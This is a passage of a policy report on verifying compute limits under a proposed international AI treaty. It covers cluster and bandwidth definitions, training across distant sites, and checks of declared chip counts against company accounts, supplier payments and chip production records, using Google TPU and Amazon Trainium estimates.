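Even the correct figure, 9.6 terabits per second, is a total for each chip. Google wires its large training pods as a three-dimensional torus, a grid in which each chip has six neighbors and the opposite edges connect. Divided equally, the total is 1,600 Gbit/s per neighbor, or 800 Gbit/s in each direction if it covers traffic both ways. All of these figures are well above the 25, 100 and 300 Gbit/s thresholds. For a slower interconnect, though, whether the chips counted as a cluster could depend on whether the threshold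 applied to a chip's total bandwidth, a single link or a single direction.

Under a better test, the inspector would add up the capacity of every connection between two groups of chips and count the groups as one cluster if the total exceeded the threshold. The MIRI draft's "aggregate" bandwidth comes close to this, but its wording is ambiguous. Thirty hosts with 1 Gbit/s connections have more than 25 Gbit/s in total if one adds up the links, yet the draft's commentary compares the limit with the speed of a single internet connection.

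The test should also use the rated speed of the installed equipment, because an operator can slow a port in software and restore it after the inspector leaves. Optical switches raise the same problem for group size. Vahdat writes that Google's switches can reconfigure hardware around failures "with no human intervention". Google designed this feature to keep long training runs going, but it would also let Google run a 9,216-chip pod as 36 separate groups of 256 during an inspection and rejoin them afterward.

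Product sheets don't show how an owner has connected its chips. They give the largest configuration on sale, which may not be the one in a particular hall, and chips from the same generation can use different layouts. According to the analyst firm NAND Research, the TPU 8i, Google's new chip for running trained models, has four chips to a board, eight boards to a group and 36 groups to a pod. That makes 1,152 chips, about an eighth of a TPU 8t pod, so an outsider who knew only that a building held eighth-generation TPUs could be wrong about pod size by a factor of about eight.

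### Training across distant sites

A location test assumes that chips in different places can't usefully train the same model, but suppliers now sell equipment intended to let them do so. Vahdat claims "near-linear scaling" for up to a million TPU 8t chips in one "logical cluster", meaning that doubling the chips would nearly double the useful work. Broadcom designed its Jericho 4 networking chip to link more than a million accelerators across data centers, according to Tom's Hardware. A completed training run on that scale would be much stronger evidence than these claims about the equipment. But the claims are enough to show why the Commerce Department was right to drop the order's single-datacenter condition, since a company with fast fiber between two buildings can treat them as one site.

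Slow links are a harder problem for the definitions. Suppose each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on different data. After each step, the sites exchange corrections to the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Ignoring overheads, the time to send one set of corrections is:

$$t = \frac{b \times P}{B}$$

Here *P* is the number of parameters, *b* is the number of bits sent for each and *B* is the bandwidth between sites. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 16 bits for each, one exchange takes 64 seconds at 25 Gbit/s. If the sites made an exchange after every step, and each step took 10 seconds to compute, the chips would be idle most of the time. But if the sites exchanged corrections only once every 500 steps, the chips would compute for 5,000 seconds and then be idle for 64, losing about 1% of their time.

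Training can tolerate such long gaps, at least at small scale. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind described a method called DiLoCo, with which eight groups of chips trained small language models about as well as usual while communicating 500 times less. In 2024, the American company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on up to 112 H100s spread over three continents. That run took roughly 6 × 10²² operations, above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold and about a seventeenth of its limit. Both results are old for this field, so they show that such training is possible but are weaker evidence of its limits.

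A developer might get around the MIRI draft's thresholds by putting nine groups of 16 H100s in nine different buildings. Each group would be just within the capacity limit, and the groups could keep their traffic below 25 Gbit/s. If they lost nothing to slow communication, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about 81 days. The 144 chips would cost about $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

The memory limit is meant to prevent this kind of distributed training, but it may be too loose. Training commonly takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so 1,280 gigabytes could hold a model of up to 80 billion parameters, minus the space needed for intermediate results. Training a 20-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion words or word fragments would reach 10²⁴ operations.

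The draft would still prohibit the scheme, because the nine groups "are networked to perform workloads together" and a separate clause forbids owners to break up a cluster to avoid the definition. But the scheme would be hard to detect, because an inspector at any one building would see a small group of chips with an ordinary internet connection. Scher and colleagues accept that the limit might have to fall to 8 H100e, but they also think finding clusters becomes "quite difficult" below about 100 chips, so a lower limit would be harder to enforce.

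A related draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors restrict the bandwidth between chips to help distinguish permitted use of a finished model from prohibited training. Low-communication training methods make this restriction less effective between sites, but it could still work within a site, where chips that share one large model have to exchange data at every step.

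An agreement can treat two halls as one cluster if they share a building or a fast cable. Halls that share neither might still be training the same model, so it is safer to use location and link tests to count chips together than to count them separately.

### Wiring, largest grouping or total count

An agreement could deal with these problems by requiring owners to declare their physical wiring. The MIRI draft's register already includes interconnects. A full declaration would list every switch, port and cable with its rated speed, and the treaty body could then work out the possible groupings itself.

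A list of a cluster's network connections would be long. If each 64-chip rack has 96 optical connections, as in Google's earlier TPU v4, a full Ironwood pod has nearly 14,000. The list would change whenever technicians rerouted or added a cable, and it would expose network designs that companies consider a competitive advantage. Inspectors would still have to check the cabling on site.

The owner could instead declare the largest grouping its equipment allows, which is the greatest number of chips that the installed switches and cables could join above a stated speed, regardless of how software currently divides them. Alder, the invented company in the specimen declaration, has 131,600 installed chips at its North site and 72,000 at South. With no fast link between the sites, its largest grouping is 131,600 chips. Adding a fast fiber connection would raise this to 203,600 chips, or about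 305,000 H100e, without adding any chips.

A declaration of this kind reveals much less than a wiring plan, and reconfiguring a switch doesn't change it. But which machines count as one cluster depends on the chosen speed threshold. If the threshold is low, almost everything Google owns could be one cluster, and if it is high, an owner can keep the connections between its machines slower than the threshold and have them exchange corrections less often.

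The simplest rule is to count every chip an owner has and ignore the links. Alder then has 244,200 chips whether or not its sites are connected, and it can't reduce the number by dividing the chips among buildings. This count overstates what an owner could put into one training run, since some chips are in storage and others serve customers. It also needs a different exemption for small holders, based on an owner's total rather than the size of each cluster. Companies under common control would have to count as one owner, or a developer could spread its chips among subsidiaries.

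For companies that design their own chips, the total count is the best basis for any limit. Their fleets are far too large for a small-owner exemption to matter, and the total remains meaningful if training across distant sites improves. The size of the largest grouping at each site is still useful as a second figure, because inspectors can use it to see where a very large run would be easiest and check chip use there first. Detailed wiring plans could then stay at the data center, where inspectors could consult them.

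## Checking the declaration against company accounts

If an agreement counts every chip a company owns, the company's accounts are an obvious place to check the total. The company had to pay for the chips, and accounting rules generally require it to record long-lived equipment as an asset.

A company's published accounts include capital expenditure, or capex, the money it spends on things it will use for years, such as land, buildings and servers. Companies listed on US stock exchanges report capex every quarter as a total in dollars.

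That total comes from the fixed-asset register, an internal list of what the company bought. A typical entry gives an item's description, cost, site and the date it entered service. The company's finance staff keep the register. Its outside auditors can examine it and tax authorities can usually demand to see it, but investors and foreign governments can't.

The register also tracks depreciation, which spreads an item's cost over its expected working life. Under the usual straight-line method:

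$$\text{book value} = \text{cost} \times \left(1 - \frac{\text{age}}{\text{useful life}}\right)$$

Book value is a poor guide to how many chips a company has, because it depends on the chips' age and the useful life the company assumes. After two and a half years, a rack of accelerators that cost $1.2 million is worth $700,000 in the books if the company assumes a useful life of six years, but $600,000 if it assumes five. An inspector would therefore want the original cost and date.

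### What the annual filings disclose

Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent $91.4 billion on capital expenditure in 2025, up from $52.5 billion in 2024, according to its *Form 10-K* (2026), the annual report it files with American regulators. Most of the money went to what Alphabet calls technical infrastructure. The table shows the lines in the report that could include TPUs.

| Line in Alphabet's accounts | End of 2025 ($ billion) | What the figure combines |
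|---|---:|---|
| Technical infrastructure in service, at cost | 203.7 | Servers, network equipment, data center land and buildings |
| Servers and network equipment | about 122 | TPUs, Nvidia GPUs, ordinary servers, switches |
| Assets not yet in service | 78.6 | Unfinished buildings, servers in assembly |
| Leases signed but not yet begun | 58.5 | Mainly data centers, starting between 2026 and 2031 |
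| Purchase commitments | 149.1 | Equipment orders, energy contracts, content licenses |

The second line comes closest to a figure for chips, but Alphabet reports it only as "approximately 60%" of the first. Chips can stay in the third line for months or years before Alphabet puts them into service. Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas* (2026) divides its property and leased assets only between the United States ($195.3 billion) and everywhere else ($66.5 billion).

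Alphabet generally depreciates servers and network equipment over six years. At the start of 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, and Meta lengthened its assumption for its own servers to five and a half.

Microsoft (2026) reported $283.2 billion of property and equipment after depreciation at the end of March 2026, up from $205.0 billion nine months earlier. Its reported capex depends partly on how long it assumes its buildings will last. From July 2026, it assumes that its data centers will last 25 years instead of 15. A lease that covers most of a building's expected life is a finance lease, which Microsoft includes in capex. A lease that covers less is usually an operating lease, which Microsoft leaves out. With longer building lives, more of its future leases will be operating leases, according to its finance chief, Amy Hood, quoted in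 PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs*.

The financial newsletter techstock01 reports in *Microsoft* that the change cut Microsoft's expected capex for 2026 from about $190 billion to $175 billion, although its investment plans stayed the same. An inspector who compared the two forecasts without reading the notes might conclude that Microsoft had canceled $15 billion of construction. The newsletter also puts Microsoft's leases that have not yet begun, mainly for data centers, at $329.1 billion.

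Amazon spends more on capex than any other hyperscaler, but Epoch AI notes that a large minority of this spending goes to warehouses and other retail infrastructure. Meta's 2025 capex of $72 billion is easier to interpret because the company has no cloud business, but outside investors will own part of its planned Hyperion data center.

None of the four companies discloses a count of in-house chips in its accounts. Epoch AI finds that the hyperscalers don't even separate AI spending from the rest of their capital expenditure.

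### How far capital spending constrains a count

Published capex is most useful for a company that buys nearly all its accelerators from one seller. Microsoft and Meta come close, since they rely mainly on Nvidia. Epoch AI took analysts' estimates of each company's share of Nvidia's data center revenue, converted them to dollars and compared them with the company's capex. For 2024, Nvidia hardware came to about 30% of capex at both companies, which seemed reasonable.

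For 2025, the comparison led Epoch to raise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's data center revenue to about 13%. If that share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia's share of Meta's capex would have fallen during a year of rapid AI construction, which Epoch considered unlikely.

Epoch also estimated Nvidia purchases directly from capex. This method put Meta at 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue and Microsoft at 18%, both about 15% lower than the 13% and 21% in Epoch's main estimates. That is good agreement for market research, but a treaty that tolerated a 15% error would let an owner of a million chips hide 150,000.

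Google and Amazon are harder cases because they buy both merchant and in-house chips. To get from capex to a number of in-house chips, an analyst needs two more figures:

$$N = \frac{S \times f}{c}$$

Here *S* is total capex, *f* is the share spent on in-house chips and *c* is the average cost of a chip. Google publishes only *S*.

Epoch AI estimates from Broadcom's disclosures that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025 and received roughly 2 million of them. The midpoint, $12.5 billion, is about 14% of Alphabet's capital expenditure and implies an average cost of $6,250 per TPU. The next table shows how the count changes under other assumptions, which are only illustrative.

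| Assumed average cost | 10% of capex on TPUs | $12.5 billion on TPUs | 20% of capex on TPUs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| $5,000 | 1.8 million | 2.5 million | 3.7 million |
| $6,250 | 1.5 million | 2.0 million | 2.9 million |
| $8,000 | 1.1 million | 1.6 million | 2.3 million |

Even if the analyst knew that Google had spent exactly $12.5 billion, raising the assumed cost per chip from $5,000 to $8,000 would lower the estimated count by more than 900,000. Because the spending share is also uncertain, the highest estimate is more than three times the lowest. An average cost also doesn't show the mix of models. Google could have spent $12.5 billion on a million chips at $4,000 and a million at $8,500, or on about 1.5 million of the more expensive chips, and the total computing power would differ.

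Small items in accounts of this size can represent many chips. Alphabet gives the share of its technical infrastructure that is servers and network equipment only as a round number, and one percentage point of that infrastructure is worth $2 billion, or more than 300,000 TPUs at $6,250 each.

Alphabet's published figures nearly balance from one year to the next. The company began 2025 with $171.0 billion of property and equipment after depreciation. Adding the year's capex, new finance leases and the increase in unpaid purchases, then subtracting depreciation, gives $247.7 billion, compared with the $246.6 billion Alphabet reported at the end of the year. Disposals and write-downs could easily explain the $1.1 billion difference, but that amount would also buy about 180,000 TPUs.

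Timing is another source of error, because Alphabet's capex figure is the cash it paid during the period, and equipment can arrive before the company pays for it. According to Alphabet's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2026), the company paid $80.6 billion in the first half of 2026, while its unpaid purchases of property and equipment rose from $15.1 billion to $29.1 billion. The cash figure therefore understated the half-year's purchases by about $14 billion, which is more than Epoch's estimate of what Google spent on TPUs in all of 2025.

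Capex can still reveal a very large discrepancy. Alphabet's first-half capex was about twice that of a year earlier, so if its declaration showed no increase in new chips, the treaty body would have reason to ask why. There might be a good explanation, such as heavy spending on buildings that year.

### Where in-house chips appear in the books

The internal register is much better evidence, but it may not list every chip in one place. The table shows where accountants would probably record the 244,200 chips that the invented company Alder listed in its specimen declaration.

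| Alder's chips | Number | Likely place in the accounts |
|---|---:|---|
| Installed at its own sites | 203,600 | Property in service |
| Installed with lessees | 14,000 | Property in service, or money owed by the customer if the lease resembles a sale |
| Awaiting installation | 18,800 | Assets not yet in service |
| Spares | 5,000 | Spare parts |
| Failed, not yet destroyed | 2,500 | Written off |
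| Engineering samples | 300 | Research expense |

An auditor who looked only at property in service would find at most 217,600 chips. The other 26,600 would be missing from the auditor's count, even though Alder had declared them and followed ordinary accounting practice.

A company that also sells its chips records the ones it holds for sale as inventory, separately from the property it uses. Alphabet's inventory grew from $2.4 billion to $10.0 billion in the first half of 2026, and Alphabet now says it consists mainly of TPU systems for customers and of devices such as Pixel phones. Google could decide to use some of those TPUs itself, and its accounts might not show the change for a while. Some sold systems may also be returned, because certain contracts contain options that Alphabet treats as rights of return.

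The cost figures are also hard to interpret. The register records what the owner paid, but an in-house chip has no public price to compare that with. Merchant chip prices are a poor substitute, since Amazon apparently pays far less for a Trainium2 than an H100 would cost. The cost of one chip can also be spread over several invoices. Alphabet sometimes buys components itself and passes them to the contract manufacturers that assemble its hardware, so the processor and the board it sits on may have different suppliers.

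Companies generally record research and development as an expense in the year they do the work, so the register may never include design costs. A $1 billion design program spread over 500,000 chips would add $2,000 to the cost of each chip, but the register would probably show only the manufacturing cost. Published research spending doesn't help isolate the design cost. Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026) reports $35.6 billion of research and development expense for the year to June 2026, which includes salaries, AI training and depreciation on research equipment.

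The register may also treat a whole rack as one asset. If technicians removed one board from a rack of Ironwood TPUs, four chips would leave the building without changing the register entry. If the company recorded the replacement board as a repair expense, four new chips would arrive without an entry. The register must list serial numbers for each rack before anyone can compare it with a chip account.

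When Google leases a data center, the landlord records the building in its accounts and Google records the chips. Alphabet's finance chief has said that the company builds most of its data centers but leases some, so a list of the buildings Google owns would miss some of the places where it keeps TPUs.

The chips a developer uses can also belong to companies outside its corporate group. Alphabet leases data centers from some companies and guarantees the debts of others. It does not combine these companies' accounts with its own because it does not direct their main activities. If one of them owned chips, Alphabet's register might omit those chips even if Google used them all. Epoch AI uses a looser definition of ownership and warns readers not to rely on its figures for financial analysis, so an inspector would also have to examine the other company's register.

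Finally, a TPU may still run after its book value reaches zero at six years. A finance department has little reason to keep careful records of equipment with no remaining value, and it may delete old entries to tidy the register. The chip account would still have to list those chips.

### Tracing between book and floor

An auditor can test a register by starting from its entries or from the equipment. In a book-to-floor test, the auditor selects entries, visits the recorded sites and checks that each item is there with the right serial number. This finds assets that a company claims but doesn't have, which concern financial auditors because companies may be tempted to overstate what they own.

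Under a limit on compute, an owner would usually gain by declaring fewer chips than it has. The book-to-floor test, which checks that each recorded chip is physically present, can't find chips that were never recorded. It is still worth doing, because a missing chip may have been moved to a secret site.

To test from floor to book, the auditor walks through a data hall, selects chips and looks for their serial numbers in the register and the chip account. This finds chips that are present but unlisted, but only in buildings that the owner has opened. The number of chips to select, in this test or in the reverse test from book to floor, depends on how small a gap the inspectors need to find.

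Tracing payments can reach beyond those buildings. The auditor lists every company that could have supplied part of an accelerator, including the design partner, foundry, memory makers, packaging plant and server assemblers. For each payment, the auditor then follows the documents in order:

1. the supplier's invoice, for the quantity and price;
2. the purchase order, for the chip model;
3. the delivery record, for the date and destination;
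4. the asset register, for the matching entries;
5. the chip account, for the serial numbers.

Suppose Alder took 54,200 good chips from the packaging plant in one quarter, declared 50,200 and sent the other 4,000 to an unlisted building. Alder would pass both physical tests, because the declared chips would all be where the register placed them and every chip in the declared halls would have an entry. The auditor would discover the 4,000-chip gap by adding up the plant's invoices and comparing the total with the declaration.

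Alder could try to prevent this by paying through a subsidiary or by having the supplier describe the chips as networking equipment. The auditor should therefore examine all payments from the whole corporate group to each supplier, however they are described, and ask each supplier directly to confirm the total. Financial auditors already send such requests to a company's banks and customers.

The auditor also has to look beyond the capex accounts. Alphabet reports some of the cash it exchanges with contract manufacturers as financing, alongside its borrowing, because of how it supplies them with components. This is not improper, but a search limited to purchases of property and equipment would miss those payments. The auditor also has to set a separate cutoff date for deliveries. If a supplier ships chips in December and receives payment in February, the auditor should compare the invoice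 with December's additions to the chip account.

Payment tracing works best when the chip program has independent suppliers. Broadcom, which supplies Google's chip program, has its own accounts and auditors, so Google couldn't easily change an invoice without Broadcom's help. If chips never leave one corporate group, the auditor would have to start with purchases from the nearest outside supplier, perhaps a foundry or memory company, and use them to work out how many chips were finished.

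### What a financial audit can establish

All four American companies already pay outside firms to audit their accounts. Relying on those audits would be cheaper for a treaty body than repeating them, but they have a different purpose. A financial audit gives reasonable, though not absolute, assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to influence investors' decisions.

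For a company as large as Alphabet, the threshold for a material error can equal the cost of a huge number of chips. A common rule of thumb starts by setting the threshold at 5% of profit before tax. Alphabet's pretax profit in 2025 was $158.8 billion, so the rule gives $7.9 billion, the cost of about 1.3 million TPUs at $6,250 each. Alphabet's auditor may use a very different figure, especially since gains on investments raised that year's profit. Auditors also test individual accounts to tighter limits. But even a tenth of the $7.9 billion would pay for more than 120,000 chips.

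Lower thresholds wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can hide chips from the treaty body without misstating its accounts. Alder could record its 4,000 undeclared chips at the correct cost, depreciate them over six years and enter the correct address in its internal register. Its financial statements would be accurate, and its auditor could approve them without comparing the register with the treaty's chip registry. A clean audit opinion would therefore be weak evidence of compliance. The treaty body also couldn't learn from it how fast the chips run, how they connect or what they compute.

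The treaty body could instead hire auditors for an agreed-upon procedures engagement, a standard arrangement in which the client specifies the tests and the auditor reports the results without giving an opinion on the accounts as a whole. The treaty body could order the two physical tests and the payment trace, and require the auditor to report every mismatch in the number of chips, however small its monetary value. Owners would have to add chip models and serial numbers to their registers and keep entries for fully depreciated chips until the chips are certified as destroyed.

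Companies would worry about revealing supplier prices, which competitors could use in their own negotiations. The auditor could see the prices and leave them out of the report, since the treaty body needs only the number of chips on each invoice and the number recorded in the chip account.

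## Checking the declaration against chip production

An auditor can trace payments to find how many chips a supplier charged for. The factories also keep counts of wafers, dies, memory stacks and finished chips. An inspector with access to these records could count an owner's new chips without knowing what anyone paid, then compare the total with the additions in the owner's chip account.

### The production balance

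A production balance follows one chip model through the factories and checks that the quantities agree at each step. The foundry tests the dies on each wafer, and the packaging plant joins the working ones to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), tests the finished packages and ships those that pass. For one period:

$$\text{chips shipped} = \frac{W \times d \times y \times p}{k} - \Delta S$$

Here *W* is the number of wafers, *d* is the number of dies on each, *y* is the yield (the share of dies that work), *k* is the number of processor dies in one chip and *p* is the share of packages that pass the final test. Δ*S* is the increase in stock held anywhere along the path, converted to finished chips.

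The table applies the balance to the quarter in which the invented company Alder received 50,200 chips, including 200 engineering samples. In this example, each wafer holds 80 dies, 75% of the dies work, and each chip needs six memory stacks.

| Step | Quantity | Who has the record |
|---|---:|---|
| Wafers started for this quarter's delivery | 1,200 | Foundry |
| Dies on those wafers | 96,000 | Foundry |
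| Working dies delivered | 72,000 | Foundry, packaging plant |
| Dies used in packaging | 51,000 | Packaging plant |
| Memory stacks used | 306,000 | Packaging plant, memory makers |
| Packages that passed the final test | 50,200 | Packaging plant |
| Chips shipped to Alder | 50,200 | Packaging plant, Alder |

The plant received 21,000 more dies than it used, which matches the growth in its stock of unused dies from 40,000 to 61,000.

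The account would not balance if Alder took another 4,000 chips and left them out. At the same pass rate, the plant would have used about 4,060 more dies and 24,400 more memory stacks. Even if Alder persuaded the packaging plant to falsify its output figures, the inspector would still find fewer dies in the storeroom than those figures imply, and more stacks in the memory makers' delivery records than they can explain.

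The best single count is the number of packages that pass the final test, because each one is a complete accelerator and the largest losses from faulty dies have already happened. Counting dies is less direct because the number per chip varies. In late 2025, for example, Nvidia's Jensen Huang showed a slide reporting sales of 6 million Blackwell GPUs. Epoch AI explains that he was counting the two dies in each package separately, so Nvidia had shipped 3 million chips in the usual sense.

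Memory makers provide the best cross-check because they are independent of the companies that make and package the processor. Their deliveries limit how many chips with HBM a plant could have finished. The wafer count is less precise but is available earliest, so it can reveal a growing stockpile of dies before anyone packages them.

### Why chip designers share the same suppliers

A company can design its own accelerator without owning any of the factories that make it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how few companies control chip production. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and dominates the packaging that leading accelerators need, with no competitor at a comparable scale or yield. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuits.

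Scher and colleagues write that most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's five-nanometer process, which probably runs in only two or three plants. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants worldwide that make cutting-edge AI chips. Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs therefore share many production lines, so inspectors at a few sites could count new chips for many owners.

China is the main exception. Its largest foundry, SMIC, makes Cambricon's accelerators, and estimates of Huawei's output come from outside analysts, who disagree. A balance for a Chinese company would need records from Chinese factories as well as any foreign suppliers.

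### Estimating Google's TPUs from Broadcom's revenue

Outsiders can't see the factory records, so they estimate chip production from financial data. Epoch AI has published a method for Google's TPUs that starts with Broadcom's revenue.

Broadcom's AI semiconductor revenue in its 2025 financial year was almost exactly $20 billion, including networking equipment. Broadcom said during the year that custom accelerators made up about 65% of this revenue, or roughly $13 billion. Epoch estimates that Google accounted for about 90% of the accelerator revenue, or about $12 billion.

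Epoch cross-checks its estimate of Google's share by starting from Broadcom's 2024 AI revenue, which was $12.2 billion, including $8–8.5 billion from custom accelerators. Meta, the other main customer, reported spending about $987 million with Broadcom that year, a figure it disclosed only because Broadcom's Hock Tan sits on Meta's board. That leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google. Alphabet's capital expenditure rose by about 75% in 2025, and if its TPU spending rose at the same rate, it reached $12–13 billion. Other analysts' models give $11–13 billion. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch warns that TPU spending may not have grown at the same rate as total capital expenditure.

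The next step is to find the price of a chip. Epoch adds up the estimated costs of the processor die, the memory, the packaging, and the remaining parts, assembly and testing. It then adds Broadcom's gross margin, the share of the selling price left after production costs:

$$\text{price} = \frac{\text{production cost}}{1 - \text{margin}}$$

At a 60% margin, a chip that costs Broadcom $1,000 to produce sells for $2,500. The table gives Epoch's estimates for the three chip models in production during 2025.

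| TPU model | Production cost | Price to Google | Median price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| v5p | $2,300–2,900 | $5,000–7,600 | $6,000 |
| v6e | $1,600–1,900 | $3,400–5,000 | $4,100 |
| v7 | $4,600–5,500 | $9,800–14,700 | $12,000 |

Epoch estimates each chip model's share of production, runs many simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and reports the middle result with a range. Dividing $12 billion in spending by an average price of $6,000 per TPU gives the same central estimate of 2 million TPUs.

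The result is very sensitive to that average. The next table shows how the count would change with Broadcom's margin if the average TPU cost Broadcom $2,400 to produce and Google's spending stayed at $12 billion.

| Broadcom's margin | Average price | TPUs bought |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | $4,800 | 2.50 million |
| 60% | $6,000 | 2.00 million |
| 65% | $6,857 | 1.75 million |
| 66⅔% | $7,200 | 1.67 million |

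Epoch considers any margin from 50% to 65% plausible. With the same spending and production cost, increasing the margin from 50% to 65% raises the price by 43% and lowers the count by 750,000 chips. Public evidence does little to narrow the range. The bank UBS estimated 55%. On an earnings call in early 2026, Tan rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said that margins on AI chips would be close to those in the rest of Broadcom's semiconductor business, which Epoch interprets as 60–65%.

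The estimate also depends on the mix of models. If $1.2 billion of the spending went to v6e chips instead of v7s, Google would have about 190,000 more TPUs. Epoch's information about the mix comes largely from conversations with analysts and other experts. Outside estimates of the v7's price range from $8,000 to $13,000, so the error could grow as the v7 replaces older models. Google could buy 1.5 million v7s with $12 billion at $8,000 each, but only 1 million at Epoch's median of $12,000.

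This is a reasonable way to estimate the size of Google's fleet from public information, but it would be a poor test of Google's declaration, because Google could omit several hundred thousand chips and its declared total would still be within the estimated range.

### Testing outside estimates against disclosed numbers

Nvidia is a favorable case for this kind of estimate, because it publishes its AI computing revenue and analysts have reported many of its prices. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia had shipped 4.3 million chips of the H100's generation outside China through October 2025, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the number at 4 million. For Blackwell, the next generation, Epoch estimated 2.54 million, about 15% below Huang's figure of 3 million. The two errors nearly cancel in the total, which is only about 2% below Huang's. An inspector who checked only the total would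 miss that the estimate included too many of the older, weaker chips and too few of the newer ones.

Amazon's Trainium2 is a harder test because Amazon doesn't report revenue from it in a form that analysts can divide by a price. Epoch first estimated 2.5 million chips, but Amazon disclosed in February 2026 that it had over 1.4 million. Epoch published its reasoning, so others can look for the source of the error.

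Much of the evidence came from Project Rainier, the group of data centers that Amazon built for Anthropic. Using satellite images and Amazon's statements, Epoch estimated that the site in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 714,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025 and that another in Madison, Mississippi, had about 320,000. To get from these two sites to Amazon's whole fleet, Epoch needed two more numbers:

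$$\text{total} = \frac{\text{chips at the two sites}}{a \times b}$$

Here *a* is the two sites' share of all the Trainium2 chips that Anthropic used, which Epoch put at 70–85%. *b* is Anthropic's share of all Trainium2 chips, which Epoch put at 60–90% and called a "rough guess". The midpoints of these ranges give a total of about 1.8 million chips. Epoch's simulation of this model gives 1.9 million, with a range of 1.3 to 2.7 million.

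Amazon's figure falls near the bottom of that range. If Epoch's counts for the two sites were right, those sites held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, not the 41% implied by the first estimate of 2.5 million. Epoch most likely overestimated how many chips Amazon had elsewhere, but the site counts could also be too high. Epoch's range for Madison alone is 190,000 to 540,000 chips, and Amazon's total doesn't show how many are there.

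Estimates based on chip production were lower. In February 2025, the bank Morgan Stanley used TSMC's allocation of packaging capacity to forecast that TSMC would make 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis estimated that production in 2025 was about four times that of 2024, which implies another 275,000 chips in 2024. The total of about 1.38 million is almost exactly what Amazon disclosed.

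That match supports counting chips at the packaging stage, but it could be partly luck. Morgan Stanley made its forecast before most of the year's production had happened, and chips leave the packaging line some time before they reach a data center. An analyst in January 2026 also could not have known which of the conflicting estimates to trust.

Amazon's disclosure also doesn't establish the size of its whole fleet. "Landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the number probably describes early February rather than the end of December. Epoch suggests allowing for an error of about 10%. The figure also leaves out Amazon's other chips. Amazon deployed an estimated 200,000 to 1 million older Trainium and Inferentia chips in 2024, each with about 30% of a Trainium2's computing power. Morgan Stanley expected TSMC to make about 180,000 of the newer Trainium3 in 2025. A treaty declaration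 would have to give a separate number for each chip model.

### What confidential supplier records would add

Factory and shipping records would replace the weakest assumptions in these estimates with counts.

| Confidential record | What it would establish | What it would leave uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Design partner's shipments | Number of each model sold to each customer | Chips from other partners |
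| Foundry's wafer log | Wafers made for each design | How many dies worked |
| Memory makers' deliveries | Upper limit on chips with HBM | Stacks in storage or used in other models |
| Packaging plant's log | Chips finished, failed and still in production | Where the chips went next |
| Final test results | Serial number and working speed of each chip | Whether the chip was later installed |

Broadcom's TPU shipment records would remove the need for Epoch's assumptions about Google's share, the price and the mix of models. Verifiers would then use the other records to check whether Broadcom's figures were complete. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a registry in which chipmakers and fabrication plants would file production volumes, specifications and sales. A treaty body could compare those filings with the owners' chip accounts.

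Even accurate records will seldom agree exactly, because chips fail, wait in storage and spend weeks in production.

Yield is the hardest of these to check. If Alder's yield fell from 75% to 72% in one quarter, the same 1,200 wafers would produce 2,880 fewer working dies. An inspector who assumed the old yield might suspect that someone had taken them. But Alder could invent a fall in yield to hide working dies. The inspector would need each batch's test results and access to the rejected dies, and should retest a sample. Some rejects may still be useful, since a chip designer can turn off the faulty part of a die and run the rest at lower capacity.

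Changes in inventory can also look suspicious. Cambricon reported producing 127,673 units in 2025 and selling 117,436. The difference of about 10,000 could be unsold stock. Epoch calculates from growth rates in the same report that Cambricon produced about 25,000 units in 2024 but sold about 39,000. Epoch attributes the extra sales to small, cheap chips that are not data center accelerators. An inspector who ignored inventory and product types would conclude that Cambricon sold 14,000 chips in 2024 that it had never made, and hid 10,000 in 2025.

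The gap caused by delivery lags grows with the size of the program. For example, if eight weeks pass between the start of packaging and shipment, a plant that ships 50,000 chips every 13 weeks has about 31,000 being packaged or waiting to ship at any time. Different accounting dates can also create a gap. Broadcom's 2025 financial year ended on November 2, two months before Google's. If Google received 2 million TPUs a year at a steady rate, about 330,000 would arrive in those two months.

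A treaty body could remove most timing differences by requiring every supplier to close its books on the same date and list its unfinished stock. It would still need to decide how large a remaining gap must be to count as evidence of a violation.

### Whose consent the records need

An agreement between only the United States and China would not secure all these records, because TSMC is in Taiwan and two of the three main memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are in South Korea. The third memory maker, Micron, is American, as are the design partners Broadcom and Marvell.

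Taiwan raises a diplomatic problem because China claims it as its territory and would probably object to a treaty that named it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by the agreement and accept inspections, much as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea could join as an ordinary party. The MIRI draft would also allow its governing council, initially the United States and China, to admit states with "specific leverage over AI development". Taiwan and South Korea would both have a strong case for a say in how inspectors treated their companies.

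The draft gives suppliers strong reasons to cooperate. AI chip production would stop at any plant where inspectors could not track it, and parties would not normally sell AI chips or chip-making machines to states outside the agreement. These rules might secure Taiwan's consent, but if negotiations failed, much of the harm would fall on Taiwan, which may have had little influence over the terms.

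The companies would have to agree as well, or their governments would have to compel them. Chip supply contracts usually keep prices, volumes and designs confidential. Google could authorize the release of its own records, but Broadcom buys the TPU wafers from TSMC, so TSMC would probably need Broadcom's permission too. The simplest solution would be to require every owner to obtain waivers from its whole supply chain before registering new chips.

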